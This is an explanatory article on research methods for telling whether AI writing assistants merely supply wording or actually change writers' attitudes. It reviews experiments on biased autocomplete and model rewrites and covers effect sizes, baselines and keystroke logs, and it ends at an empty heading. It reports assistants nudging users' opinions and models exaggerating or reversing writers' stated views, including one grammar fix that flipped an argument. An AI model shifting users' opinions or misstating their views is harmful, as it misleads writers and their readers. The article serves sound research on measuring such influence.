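# Telling Copied AI Wording from Real Attitude Change in People Who Write with AI Assistance

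## What a change in assisted writing could mean

An AI writing assistant suggests words to someone as they write. It runs on a language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Gmail, Google Docs and Microsoft Word all offer one. A common kind shows an inline suggestion, a continuation in grey at the cursor, which the writer accepts with a key press or ignores by typing on. The assistant may favour one side of a disputed subject, either because someone set it up to or because of its training. People who write with such a biased assistant tend to produce text that favours the same side, but it is much harder to establish whether their own attitudes have changed.

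A woman might be unsure whether schools should use standardized tests, and put herself at 3 on a scale from 1 (they should not) to 5 (they should). She starts a short post with "Standardized tests are" and pauses, and her AI writing assistant suggests "the fairest way to compare students from different schools." She presses Tab to accept, adds a line of her own about a cousin whose scores got him into a college that had never heard of his high school, and posts it. Anyone who reads the post will think she supports the tests. She may support them by now, or she may still be unsure and have accepted the suggestion just to finish the paragraph.

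### Text, survey answer, attitude over time

Readers of the post can see only its expressed stance, which is the position the text conveys, whatever its writer thinks. Researchers measure expressed stance by having judges rate texts without knowing how the writers produced them. If a researcher surveys the woman right after she posts, her answer is evidence about her attitude, which is her own evaluation of the issue. If she answers 4 but would have answered 3 had she written alone, using the assistant has caused an attitude shift. The researcher asks again a month later, after she has seen no more suggestions on the subject. If her answer is still higher than it would have been without the assistant, she has undergone durable attitude change. If the difference has gone, the shift was temporary and may have lasted only minutes.

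AI assistance can change the attitude a text conveys without changing the writer's mind. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100 and to write a paragraph on each. A language model then produced a second paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When they read the AI-assisted versions, they judged the writers to be 4.5 points more politically extreme, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, although the writers' recorded opinions were the same for both versions.

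### What may have happened at the Tab key

At least half a dozen explanations could account for the sentence the woman accepted, and it would read the same under each. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) provides useful material on most of them. In the study, 19 people wrote about social media with an assistant set up to praise it or to criticize it. Straight afterwards, the researchers replayed each session on screen, paused where suggestions had appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. People can't always report their own reasons accurately, so these accounts show which explanations are plausible but not how common each one is.

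The most mundane explanation is that she used the suggested sentence because it was convenient. "It takes more effort for me to come up with it myself," one of the 19 said, comparing that with reading a suggestion and deciding whether to agree. If that is all that happened, her attitude has not changed. In logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, Bhat and colleagues found that people with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Reading suggestions also takes time. The writers may instead have saved themselves the effort of thinking up a point.

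She may also have liked the phrasing. The participant who talked about effort accepted one suggestion that they would have framed differently, explaining, "I like the way it's written." Wording adoption means using the assistant's words or phrases, whether or not the writer agrees with them. People do the same with a well-written line from a newspaper.

A writer may also fail to notice a misstatement. "The fairest way" is a strong claim, and a person who thinks tests are fair enough may let it through. One participant in *Reactive Writers* was unsure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, and so deleted the word "overall" from a sentence calling it good for society. A faster writer would have left it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger error. Language models were given student essays from 2021 on self-driving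 cars, along with an expert's comments, and asked to revise them. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons. A model told to fix only the grammar reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The student never saw that edit, so the example shows how a misstatement can get into a draft, but not whether the writer would have caught it.

Röttger and colleagues come closer to that question. Their writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23 percent of cases, mostly by a few words, although most of them said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme. They may have missed the exaggeration, or they may have noticed it and accepted it because the prose was clearer. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a pop-up warning about such distortions did not reliably increase editing, which is some evidence against the explanation that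 writers simply didn't know AI exaggerates. But a general warning does not show writers which clause is exaggerated, so they could still miss it even if they know that AI exaggerates.

Assisted text that leans towards one side can even state the writer's view more accurately. Perhaps the woman did think tests were fair and had never found the words for it. One interviewee described agreeing with points that "I hadn't actually thought of at the time". Writers in the British study preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63 percent of the time, and in 52 percent of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they can hardly have chosen the AI's to save effort. The AI paragraph may have better expressed a view they already held, or it may have changed their view, since a writer whose opinion had just drifted towards the paragraph would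 also report that it matched.

In the remaining two explanations, the writer's attitude does change. One participant who had written with the critical assistant said, "The suggestion kinda convinced me that the cons are more." The change may be temporary, because one side's arguments are fresh in the writer's mind and she has just endorsed them in writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, point to self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm attitudes work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. A person who has just written in favour of tests may conclude that she favours them. The change may instead last, so that she still favours them a month later, but the two cases can look exactly alike at the end of the session.

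Convenience, phrasing and persuasion can also combine in one short essay, as they did for the participant who reported being convinced. This participant read every suggestion to the end at first, admired how well the sentences were built, and took the polish as a sign of expertise, then after about four sentences began pressing Tab without reading the suggestions through.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

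Texts alone are enough to find out whether an assistant leans toward one side of an issue. A researcher can have some people write with the assistant and others without it, then compare the stances that readers find in the two sets of texts. A consistent difference shows that the assistant leans, but it doesn't establish whether the people who used it now think differently, because every explanation above would produce that difference.

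If the writers only adopted the AI's wording, they will vote and argue as they did before, but their text could still mislead others. Anyone who gauges public opinion by counting posts will misjudge it, and readers may be swayed. When Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from their study to 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. If the writers' attitudes changed, the influence will continue after they close the document. Showing a writer how a stranger would read her draft might help her notice where it misstates her view, but it would do little if she now believes what the draft says.

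### Comparing groups

Nobody can observe what the woman would have written, or answered, without the assistant, so researchers compare groups. In the simplest experiment, they randomly assign people either to write with the assistant or to a control group that does the same task without it. With enough people, random assignment puts similar proportions of enthusiasts, sceptics and fast typists in both groups, so researchers can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the assistant.

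Random assignment guards against existing differences only between the groups it creates. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly allowed 55 of them to use a language model. They then sorted those 55 by how much of the essay the model had written, and reported that heavy use led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral. But each person chose how heavily to use the model. People with no strong opinion about money may have let the model write more, in which case some of the neutrality was there before they used it.

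Researchers usually compare attitudes using rating scales, such as 1 to 5 from "no" to "yes", or 0 to 100 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Raw points on different scales are not directly comparable. Half a point on a 1-to-5 scale is an eighth of its range, the same share as 12.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale. To compare results across scales, researchers often use the effect size d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean.

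Here is an invented example. After writing about standardized tests, the control group averages 3.0 and the assisted group 3.3, and the standard deviation in both is 1.2. Then

d = (3.3 − 3.0) / 1.2 = 0.25.

If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 percent of the assisted group score above the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect. A difference this small can't be seen in any one person, but it could be important across a large population.

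The figure of 0.3 is an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different one. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. With 500 people in each group, the interval in the example runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so a true difference of zero looks unlikely. With 50 in each group, it runs from about −0.17 to 0.77, so the same average shift is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Researchers would call the smaller study's result not statistically significant, which readers often mistake for proof that there was no effect.

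Jakesch and colleagues had participants write about social media with a biased assistant or with none, then had judges label each sentence and averaged the labels on a scale from −1 to 1. Assisted texts differed from the control group's by 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.33. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.58 gives a d of 0.5. For the survey question that followed, d was 0.22 with the assistant that favoured social media and 0.19 with the one that opposed it. A single coarse survey question has more random error than an average over several sentences, and random error widens the spread of scores, which makes d smaller even where the underlying change is just as big. The survey's d is somewhat under half the text's, but that ratio therefore doesn't show how much of the change in the text was a change of mind.

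### How the question arose

Engineers had long judged predictive text by how fast and accurately people typed with it. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) looked instead at what people wrote. In the study, 38 people reviewed restaurants they knew on a phone keyboard that offered phrases skewed towards praise or towards complaint. Reviews contained more praise with the positive phrases, but star ratings collected before and after the writing did not differ significantly between the two keyboards. With only 38 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), by the same three researchers, found that image captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. In *Interacting with next-phrase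 suggestions* (2022), an earlier study by Bhat with other colleagues, a participant trying to pan a film complained, "Even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively." Participants whose opinion of the film already matched the system's slant mostly did not notice it. Larger language models could produce whole arguments, and in 2023 Jakesch and colleagues ran an experiment on a public issue rather than reviews. By 2026 a team that included Mor Naaman, who had also worked on the 2023 experiment, had extended it to standardized testing, the death penalty and votes for felons. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News, 2026) reported that survey answers moved towards the assistant's side even among people who had accepted none of its suggestions.

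## Separating the writer's words and views from the assistant's

Researchers need a record of the writing process to tell who accepted none of the suggestions and how much of a text came from suggestions. Bhat and colleagues used a mock-up of a Reddit page, where a suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The text editor logged the time of each keystroke, cursor movements, every suggestion displayed, and whether the writer accepted, edited or ignored it.

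A program can replay such a log and label each word of the finished text by its origin. Suppose the woman writing about standardized tests types "Standardized tests are", presses Tab to accept "the fairest way to compare students from different schools," and then types the line about her cousin. Her first three words and the line about her cousin are self-written text, and the rest of the opening sentence is accepted text. If she later changes "the fairest way" to "a fair way", the accepted passage is no longer entirely the assistant's. Edited passages should have their own category, because a small edit can greatly change a claim and shows that the writer read at least some of the words before keeping them.

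The labels show where the characters came from, which is not always where the idea came from. One of the 19 people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt that using a suggestion verbatim was copying, and so reworded it, saying "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." A log would count the reworded sentence as self-written. Researchers can catch plain retyping by comparing what the writer typed with the suggestions shown earlier in that session, but this check will miss a good paraphrase. The opposite error occurs when a writer accepts a suggestion that matches what she was about to type, and the log credits the assistant with the sentence. The editor's log also misses the use of a chatbot in another window, unless the writer pastes from it and a large block of text appears at once.

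### Dividing up the stance of a text

Once a program has divided the text, judges can rate the stance of the accepted and self-written parts separately, without knowing which is which. If the judges use one scale throughout, and the shares count the same units as the ratings (sentences, say, or words), then

total stance = (accepted share × stance of accepted text) + (self-written share × stance of self-written text).

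Take a scale from −1, wholly against, to 1, wholly in favour, and an invented writer who takes 30 percent of her text from the assistant. The accepted part scores 0.8 and the part she typed scores 0.1, so the total is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

More than three quarters of the score comes from less than a third of the text. A reader would think the writer is a mild supporter, although what she typed is close to neutral.

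To measure how much the assistant changed, researchers also need a control group that writes without it. If the control group averages 0.1, the self-written text has not shifted, and the whole increase of 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.21 comes from the accepted text. If the control group averages −0.1, the total increase is 0.41, of which accepted text accounts for 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and self-written text for 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

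For a group of writers, an analyst has to multiply each person's share of accepted text by that text's stance score before averaging. Suppose one person takes half her text from the assistant and that half scores 1.0, while another takes a tenth and it scores 0.2. Accepted text adds 0.50 to the first person's total and 0.02 to the second's, an average of 0.26. Multiplying the average share (0.3) by the average stance (0.6) gives 0.18, which is too low because the person who accepted more text also accepted stronger claims.

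Sentences of mixed origin are harder to classify. If a writer types "Standardized tests are" and accepts the assistant's ending, a judge who sees only the typed words has to call them neutral. Researchers can instead have judges rate the whole sentence and assign it to whichever source supplied most of the words. Either rule is defensible if researchers choose it before they see the results, and it is worth checking whether the other rule would change the conclusion.

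The words a writer accepts from the assistant affect what she types next, so the self-written score may not reflect her real view even though it excludes the assistant's words. If she accepts a sentence in favour of tests, her next sentence needs to follow from it. One interviewee accepted a generic sentence about social media connecting people and then described a personal experience, explaining, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." The experience may be real and the writer sincere, but it shows only that this person could support the point, and people can often support points on both sides of an issue.

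The self-written score can also move away from the assistant's side when the writer's view hasn't changed. A writer working alone might make two points for standardized tests and two against, for an overall score of 0. If an assistant that favours tests supplies the two points in favour, she might accept those and type only the two against. Her overall score is still 0, but her self-written text now scores −1 because she had no need to type the favourable points. If many people in a study write this way, the self-written text could hide a real attitude shift towards the assistant's side.

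A shift towards the assistant's side in the text people wrote themselves therefore shows that the assistant influenced more than the words they accepted. Researchers still have to ask people about their attitudes, because the shift doesn't show that those changed.

### How suggested ideas get into text that people type themselves

Bhat and colleagues studied this wider influence by tracking topics rather than stance. They used the logs of a published experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media. In the cleaned data, 462 people wrote without an assistant, 423 with one that praised social media and 406 with one that criticized it. The assisted writers took about 31 percent of their text from suggestions on average, and the median writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay. Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the essays and suggestions into 20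 topics, such as addiction, bullying and global connectivity, which they had checked and regrouped by hand.

If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean the topic was four times as likely to appear. If 10 percent of people would mention addiction without seeing a suggestion about it, an odds ratio of 3.97 means about 31 percent would mention it after seeing one. Some of that increase is automatic, because anyone who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction then has it in their essay. When the researchers counted only self-written text, the odds ratio fell to 1.65, which would raise the same 10 percent to about 15. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic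 in the essay, about two of which the writers had typed themselves.

These figures probably overstate the influence, because the suggestions depended on what the writer had already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about teenagers constantly using their phones will get suggestions about addiction, and will then write about addiction as they had already planned. The odds ratio would therefore be above 1 even if everyone ignored the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal".

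The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one devoted more to global connectivity. Because assignment was random, the assistants caused these differences. But the comparison covers whole essays, including sentences people accepted from the assistant. The evidence on self-written text alone is weaker because it is correlational, although it fits what people described in the interviews.

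Bhat and colleagues used those interviews to build a three-step account of how writers take up ideas, including ideas they don't accept word for word. In the first step, which they call attention capture, the writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears, and reading it displaces the thought. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." In the larger set of logs, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a session that lasted about 250. The researchers used the control group's pauses to simulate when suggestions would have appeared, and got 72 seconds of screen time. They attribute the extra 40 seconds or so to people weighing up suggestions.

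Next the writer decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly based on whether she agrees with it, which the researchers call agreement-governed inclusion. Weak agreement can be enough. One participant had planned to write more about the positives of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". The participant already knew that harassment happens online, and their beliefs about social media may not have changed at all. The assistant affected which of those beliefs went into the essay, and an essay made up of true criticisms of something reads as opposition to it.

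In the third step, post-hoc personalization, the writer adapts a suggestion she has accepted by shortening it, swapping words or adding an example from her own life. Writers did something similar with suggestions they had rejected. One wanted to put their own "spin" on a rejected suggestion. Another said, "I wouldn't have thought of these things like 'misinformation' or 'hate speech' by myself." Bhat and colleagues suggest that this step could persuade writers, since people tend to be moved by arguments they have elaborated themselves, but they did not measure attitudes before and after their sessions.

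Two participants who disagreed with the assistant's suggestions wrote on the suggested topic to argue the other side. One of them said of a suggestion, "it made me want to push back at it." A count of topics would show that the assistant had influenced both, which in a sense it had, but a measure of stance would show that they had moved away from its view. A study that counts only topics therefore can't distinguish writers the assistant persuaded from writers who reacted against it.

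### When the finished text misstates its writer

Keystroke logs are less useful when a language model writes or rewrites a whole paragraph, since nearly all the words are the assistant's. To judge whether such a paragraph matches the writer's view, researchers need a measure of that view that doesn't come from the text. Röttger and colleagues gave each writer three propositions on British politics from a pool of 100. Writers rated their agreement with each proposition from 0 to 100 before writing anything. The researchers then randomly assigned which model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) would write the second paragraph, and whether it would work from the rating alone, from bullet points or from the writer's full paragraph.

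As the previous section described, the writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and readers took them to be more extreme than they seemed in their own prose. Readers' impressions were also less accurate with AI assistance than without it when the researchers compared them with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. This suggests that the more extreme impressions weren't correcting for people underselling their views in their own paragraphs.

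Giving the model a writer's full paragraph, rather than only a rating or bullet points, roughly halves how far the AI-assisted text strays from the writer, but a considerable difference remains. Readers rated paragraphs on 20 traits, each on a 0-to-100 scale. The average difference between the AI-assisted and human paragraphs was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. With the full paragraph, the difference was 6.0 points when the model was told to improve it and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it.

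Instructing the model and warning the writers both did little. In a later study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added an instruction to the model's prompt to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the pop-up warnings described earlier preferred the AI version about as often as people who saw none, even though they had to acknowledge a warning before they could edit the AI paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own.

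The main study could not have detected an attitude shift in its writers. In the published procedure, they rated each proposition only once, before writing. The same team's persuasion experiment did collect ratings before and after, but from people who only read the paragraphs. A second rating from the writers would still have been hard to interpret, because for each proposition every writer first composed a paragraph alone and then worked on the AI's version, which left no group without AI for comparison. Spelling out one's own reasons can also change how strongly one holds a view.

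Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those (1,477 of 2,835), they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. The model may have put into words a view the writer already held (articulation), or the writer may have taken on the paragraph's view and then recognized it as her own (adoption). For example, a writer might rate a proposition at 70 and approve a paragraph that readers place at 80. If she would still answer 70 afterwards, the paragraph overstates her view, and she either missed this or tolerated it. If she would now answer 80, her view may have changed, or it may have been nearer 80 all along and her first answer was hasty.

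When the model received only a number, it had to come up with the reasons itself. A writer who says the resulting paragraph better reflects her opinion can't be responding to better wording of reasons she supplied. She may be recognizing reasons she already held but hadn't written down, or she may have just acquired them. Most writers preferred the AI paragraph under every kind of input, including the bare number, so better wording of their own reasons can't fully explain the preference. Comparing how often writers said "better reflects my opinion" under each input would show how much that answer depends on reasons the model introduced, but it wouldn't separate reasons writers recognized from reasons they picked up.

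A writer's preference for a text is poor evidence that the text matches her opinion. In the study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues had the model produce several candidate paragraphs, then used two further models, trained on readers' ratings, to select the candidate closest in stance to the writer's own prose. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. If people chose AI paragraphs because they matched their opinions, the selected paragraphs should have been more popular, but the share who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 percent. The selected paragraphs also made their writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual AI paragraphs did, so people may have preferred the usual ones for their polish.

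A more direct method is to ask the writer to rate her own attitude and the paragraph's stance on the same scale. If she rates herself at 70 and the paragraph at 80, she knows that it overstates her view and has let it pass. If she rates both at 70 but readers rate the paragraph at 80, she has missed the exaggeration. If she rated herself at 70 beforehand and now rates both at 80, adoption is a serious possibility, but only a comparison group can show that the AI paragraph caused the change.

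### Altered meaning or altered style

Other researchers have compared texts before and after a model rewrote them, without a writer approving the result. Abdulhai and colleagues used first drafts by 86 students and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. To measure how much each revision changed an essay, they converted the essays into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. Revisions by three language models moved the essays much further, and mostly in the same direction.

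Abdulhai and colleagues stress that this happened even when they asked only for minimal edits. But the prompt they label "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," and a model that followed it would be right to change a good deal. Their separate prompt for grammar edits fits its label better. In most of the comparisons, though, the models also had an expert's comments, which asked for changes to claims and evidence as well as wording. On one of the embedding measures, grammar edits made without the comments moved the essays only about a third as far. The reversed conclusion about self-driving cars, described in the previous section, shows that a model can turn a student's argument around when asked to fix the grammar. The researchers write that conclusions changed frequently and give examples, but a count would be more useful for judging the risk to an ordinary user.

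From their experiment on money and happiness, they conclude that essays written largely by the model "fail to convey users' actual opinions", but their questionnaires covered AI and writing and never had people rate whether money leads to happiness. A neutral essay may have misrepresented someone with a firm view, or it may have suited someone who had none. The heavy users reported less of their own voice in their essays than the control group did. This is good evidence that they adopted the model's wording, and they were evidently aware of doing so. It doesn't establish that they disagreed with their essays, since a person can fully agree with an essay that sounds nothing like her.

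For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute tested rewriting on shorter texts. They had models turn existing arguments into social media posts and improve existing posts, with an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The models still consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, according to Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026). The same instruction asked for clear and concise posts of two or three sentences, and some requests asked for a more engaging version. A rewrite under those conditions can easily lose a "usually" or an "in some cases", which makes the stance stronger. Lost qualifiers would make posts on both sides more extreme, though, so they wouldn't explain a lean towards one side.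 Such small shifts could accumulate across online networks and move broader opinion, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026). They would only reach a network if writers left them in. The test involved no writers, so it can't show how many would do so, but the low rate of editing in the British study suggests that many would.

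Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They had three language models polish or rewrite human-written texts, including Reddit stories and research abstracts from before ChatGPT, and concluded that the core content survived while styles converged. The rewritten texts generally varied less in prose complexity, with significant reductions in variance ranging from 21 to 50 percent. The evidence that content survived is again based on embeddings. The researchers scored how similar each original was to its rewrite, and 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

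Two essays can have a high embedding similarity score and still take different stances. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" share a subject and every word, so an embedding may barely distinguish them, and one reversed sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long essay. Sensitivity to wording also weakens the evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues. The models in their study cut the students' pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used far more adjectives. Such edits could move an essay's embedding a long way without changing any of its claims. Neither a high similarity score nor a large distance can therefore show whether a writer's position changed.

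Readers' judgments of the texts are a better guide, and by those judgments the findings are compatible. When a model polishes a full draft, most of the content probably survives, but readers' impressions of the writer shift by a few points, and the model occasionally reverses a claim. Someone studying style could reasonably say the meaning was preserved, but for someone studying opinion, a shift of a few points in the same direction across many writers would be the main result.

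Style can also distort measurements of stance. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a writer's political party from text. The classifiers mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often when a model had rewritten the texts, even though the researchers had asked the models only to polish or rephrase. Human readers may make a similar error. In the British study, the more confident a writer seemed, the more extreme readers thought the writer's politics were (correlation 0.60). So when accepted text scores 0.8 in the decomposition, some of that score may be due to fluent, confident prose rather than the text's claims. Researchers can check this by giving their judges pairs of texts that make identical claims, one plain and one polished, and comparing the stance ratings.

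### Comparing people who accepted suggestions with people who refused them

A keystroke log makes it easy to split the assisted group by how much each person accepted, but the writers decided that for themselves. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, the most common reason for accepting a suggestion was that the writer broadly agreed with it. So if the people who accepted a lot end up closer to the assistant's side than those who accepted nothing, they may have been closer before they started writing, and the difference doesn't show that accepting suggestions changed their minds.

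The gap this produces can be large even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose 100 people write with an assistant that favours standardized tests. Half of them support the tests and would answer 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, and half oppose them and would answer 2. Forty of the supporters and 10 of the opponents accept the assistant's suggestions, and the rest refuse. If nobody's attitude changes, those who accepted will average (40 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 3.6 in a survey afterwards, and those who refused will average 2.4. A careless analyst would report that accepting suggestions shifted attitudes by 1.2 points.

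A baseline survey helps because the analyst can compare accepters and refusers who gave the same answer before writing. That would remove the gap completely in this example, but not in real data, because a single answer measures an attitude only roughly, and two people who both circle 3 can differ in how much they know about the subject and how easily they are swayed. A writer who finds the first suggestion persuasive is also more likely to accept the second and third, so a high acceptance rate may result from a change of mind rather than cause it. The same difficulties apply to comparing heavy and light users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, where 12 of the 55 people who could use the model refused to let it write their essay at all.

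The safe comparison is between everyone who had the assistant, including people who refused to use it, and everyone in the control group. This measures the average effect of having the assistant available, which is slightly different from the effect of using it. Researchers can also isolate the effect of individual suggestions by randomizing them, for example by having the program decide at random whether to show one each time the writer pauses, although this randomizes only what people see, not what they accept.

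In other fields, researchers often estimate the effect on people who took up a treatment by dividing the average effect by the share who took it up. If the assisted group ends 0.3 points above the control group and 60 percent of its members accepted at least one suggestion, the estimate for those who accepted is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 points. This assumes that the assistant had no effect on the views of those who refused. The assumption is reasonable for people who never swallowed a pill, but everyone in the assisted group may have read the suggestions, and some of the interviewees kept thinking about the ones they had rejected. If reading alone moved the refusers by 0.1 points, the estimate for those who accepted falls to about 0.43. Researchers can't work out this correction from the log, which records that a suggestion was on the screen but not what the person thought of it.

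## Surveying attitudes before and after the writing task

The simplest way to find out what people think after writing with an assistant is a post-task survey, given in the same session. In their social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" only after the writing task.

With a randomly assigned control group, this design can detect an attitude shift even though it measures each person only once, but it can't show whose attitudes changed. In the group with the favourable assistant, 45 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The extra supporters might all have come from the undecided, or some opponents might have changed sides.

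### What a baseline adds

A baseline survey, taken before the writing task, lets researchers compare people who started with the same attitude. It also shows whose answers can't rise because they already chose 5 on a 1-to-5 scale.

The bigger benefit of asking beforehand is usually precision. People's opinions on an issue differ far more than an assistant is likely to move them, which makes the shift hard to detect. Someone's earlier answer predicts much of their later one, so an analyst can remove that part of the variation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared survey designs across six studies and found that measuring opinions beforehand made the estimates much more precise and tended to leave the results unchanged. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, researchers would need about 1,000 people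 without a baseline and between 200 and 600 with one.

A much larger test did find smaller effects when people gave a baseline opinion. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults. In one, some people learned that foreign aid makes up about 1 percent of the federal budget. For each person and experiment, the researchers randomly decided whether to ask for an opinion beforehand. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, as studies of writing assistants do, a baseline reduced the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by a median of 41 percent. It also made the effects about 21 percent smaller on average.

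Jordan and colleagues still recommend a baseline for most purposes. They simulated a true effect of d = 0.2, assuming that a baseline shrinks the effect by 20 percent and halves the standard error. With about 400 people, the simulated study detected the effect 89 percent of the time with a baseline and 52 percent without one. Despite the shrinkage, the estimate with a baseline was also closer to the true effect on average. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally close. The abstract of a later version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a little more cautiously recommends baselines in "many" applications. The treatments in these experiments took only seconds to read, so the shrinkage could be larger or smaller when people spend several minutes writing.

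### When to measure it

The easiest time to survey attitudes is just before the writing task. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) asked people for their stance on remote work before they wrote about it. Jakesch and colleagues decided against asking beforehand to avoid commitment effects. A person who has just told a researcher that standardized tests are unfair may feel bound to say so again, even if she has changed her mind. The question may also alert her to the purpose of the study, or start her thinking about arguments before the assistant supplies any.

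Researchers face a similar choice about when to ask background questions, such as how strongly someone identifies with a party. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) explains that asking before the treatment can influence how people respond to it, while asking afterwards lets the treatment influence the answers.

Putting other questions between the baseline and the task may not help much. Jordan and colleagues found that the distance between the two measurements made very little difference. If anything, effects were slightly smaller when the questions were further apart. But most people finished those surveys in five to ten minutes, which is not long enough to forget much.

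Researchers can also take a baseline survey weeks before the writing task, as Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in the second of their 2026 experiments (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The 1,097 participants later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. By then they were less likely to remember their exact answers, and the earlier survey may not have seemed connected to the writing. The delay may well reduce the pressure to be consistent, but Jordan and colleagues tested only gaps within a single survey, so their results don't show by how much.

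A longer wait between the baseline survey and the writing task can also make the baseline less useful. People may change their minds because of something in the news, and their earlier answers will then predict their later ones less well. If the correlation between the two answers is r, adjusting for the baseline leaves a share of 1 − r² of the original variance. With r = 0.7, that share is 0.51, so 510 people with a baseline give about the same precision as 1,000 without. With r = 0.4, it takes 840 people, and the study would lose its advantage in precision if more than 16 percent of people failed to return for the writing task. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes more generally that the expected gain in precision assumes the design doesn't reduce the sample.

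Researchers can keep this dropout from making the groups different by assigning people to the assistant or the control group when they return to write, rather than at the baseline survey. The results will then apply only to the kind of people who return, but the comparison between groups will be fair.

### Why people cannot supply the baseline afterwards

Asking people after the task what they used to think avoids the problems of commitment and dropout. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of their study whether, before taking part, they had believed social media was good for society. Since the groups were randomly assigned, their real earlier opinions should have been about the same, but using the assistant shifted the opinions they recalled by 14 percent of a standard deviation.

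Participants' current opinions had moved by about 20 percent of a standard deviation. If an analyst subtracted their recalled past opinions as a baseline, only about 6 percent would remain, assuming the answers to both questions were similarly spread out. The rest would disappear because participants' recollections of their past opinions had shifted in the same direction.

Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They used the recalled answers instead to estimate whether each participant had already agreed with the assistant. Those who seemed to have agreed accepted more suggestions. But someone the assistant had just persuaded might remember having always held that view, and the analysis would then count her as having already agreed. The link between earlier agreement and acceptance may therefore be weaker than it looks.

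People's memory for their own opinions is poor even over a few minutes. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups, about 30 percent of people who gave a baseline answer gave a different one the second time. Half of those said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11 percent reported a change in the wrong direction. Some of those who reported no change may have been right, because a person wavering between 3 and 4 can easily give each answer once without changing her mind. But a researcher relying on their memories would still not recover their first answers.

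### Testing whether the baseline changes the result

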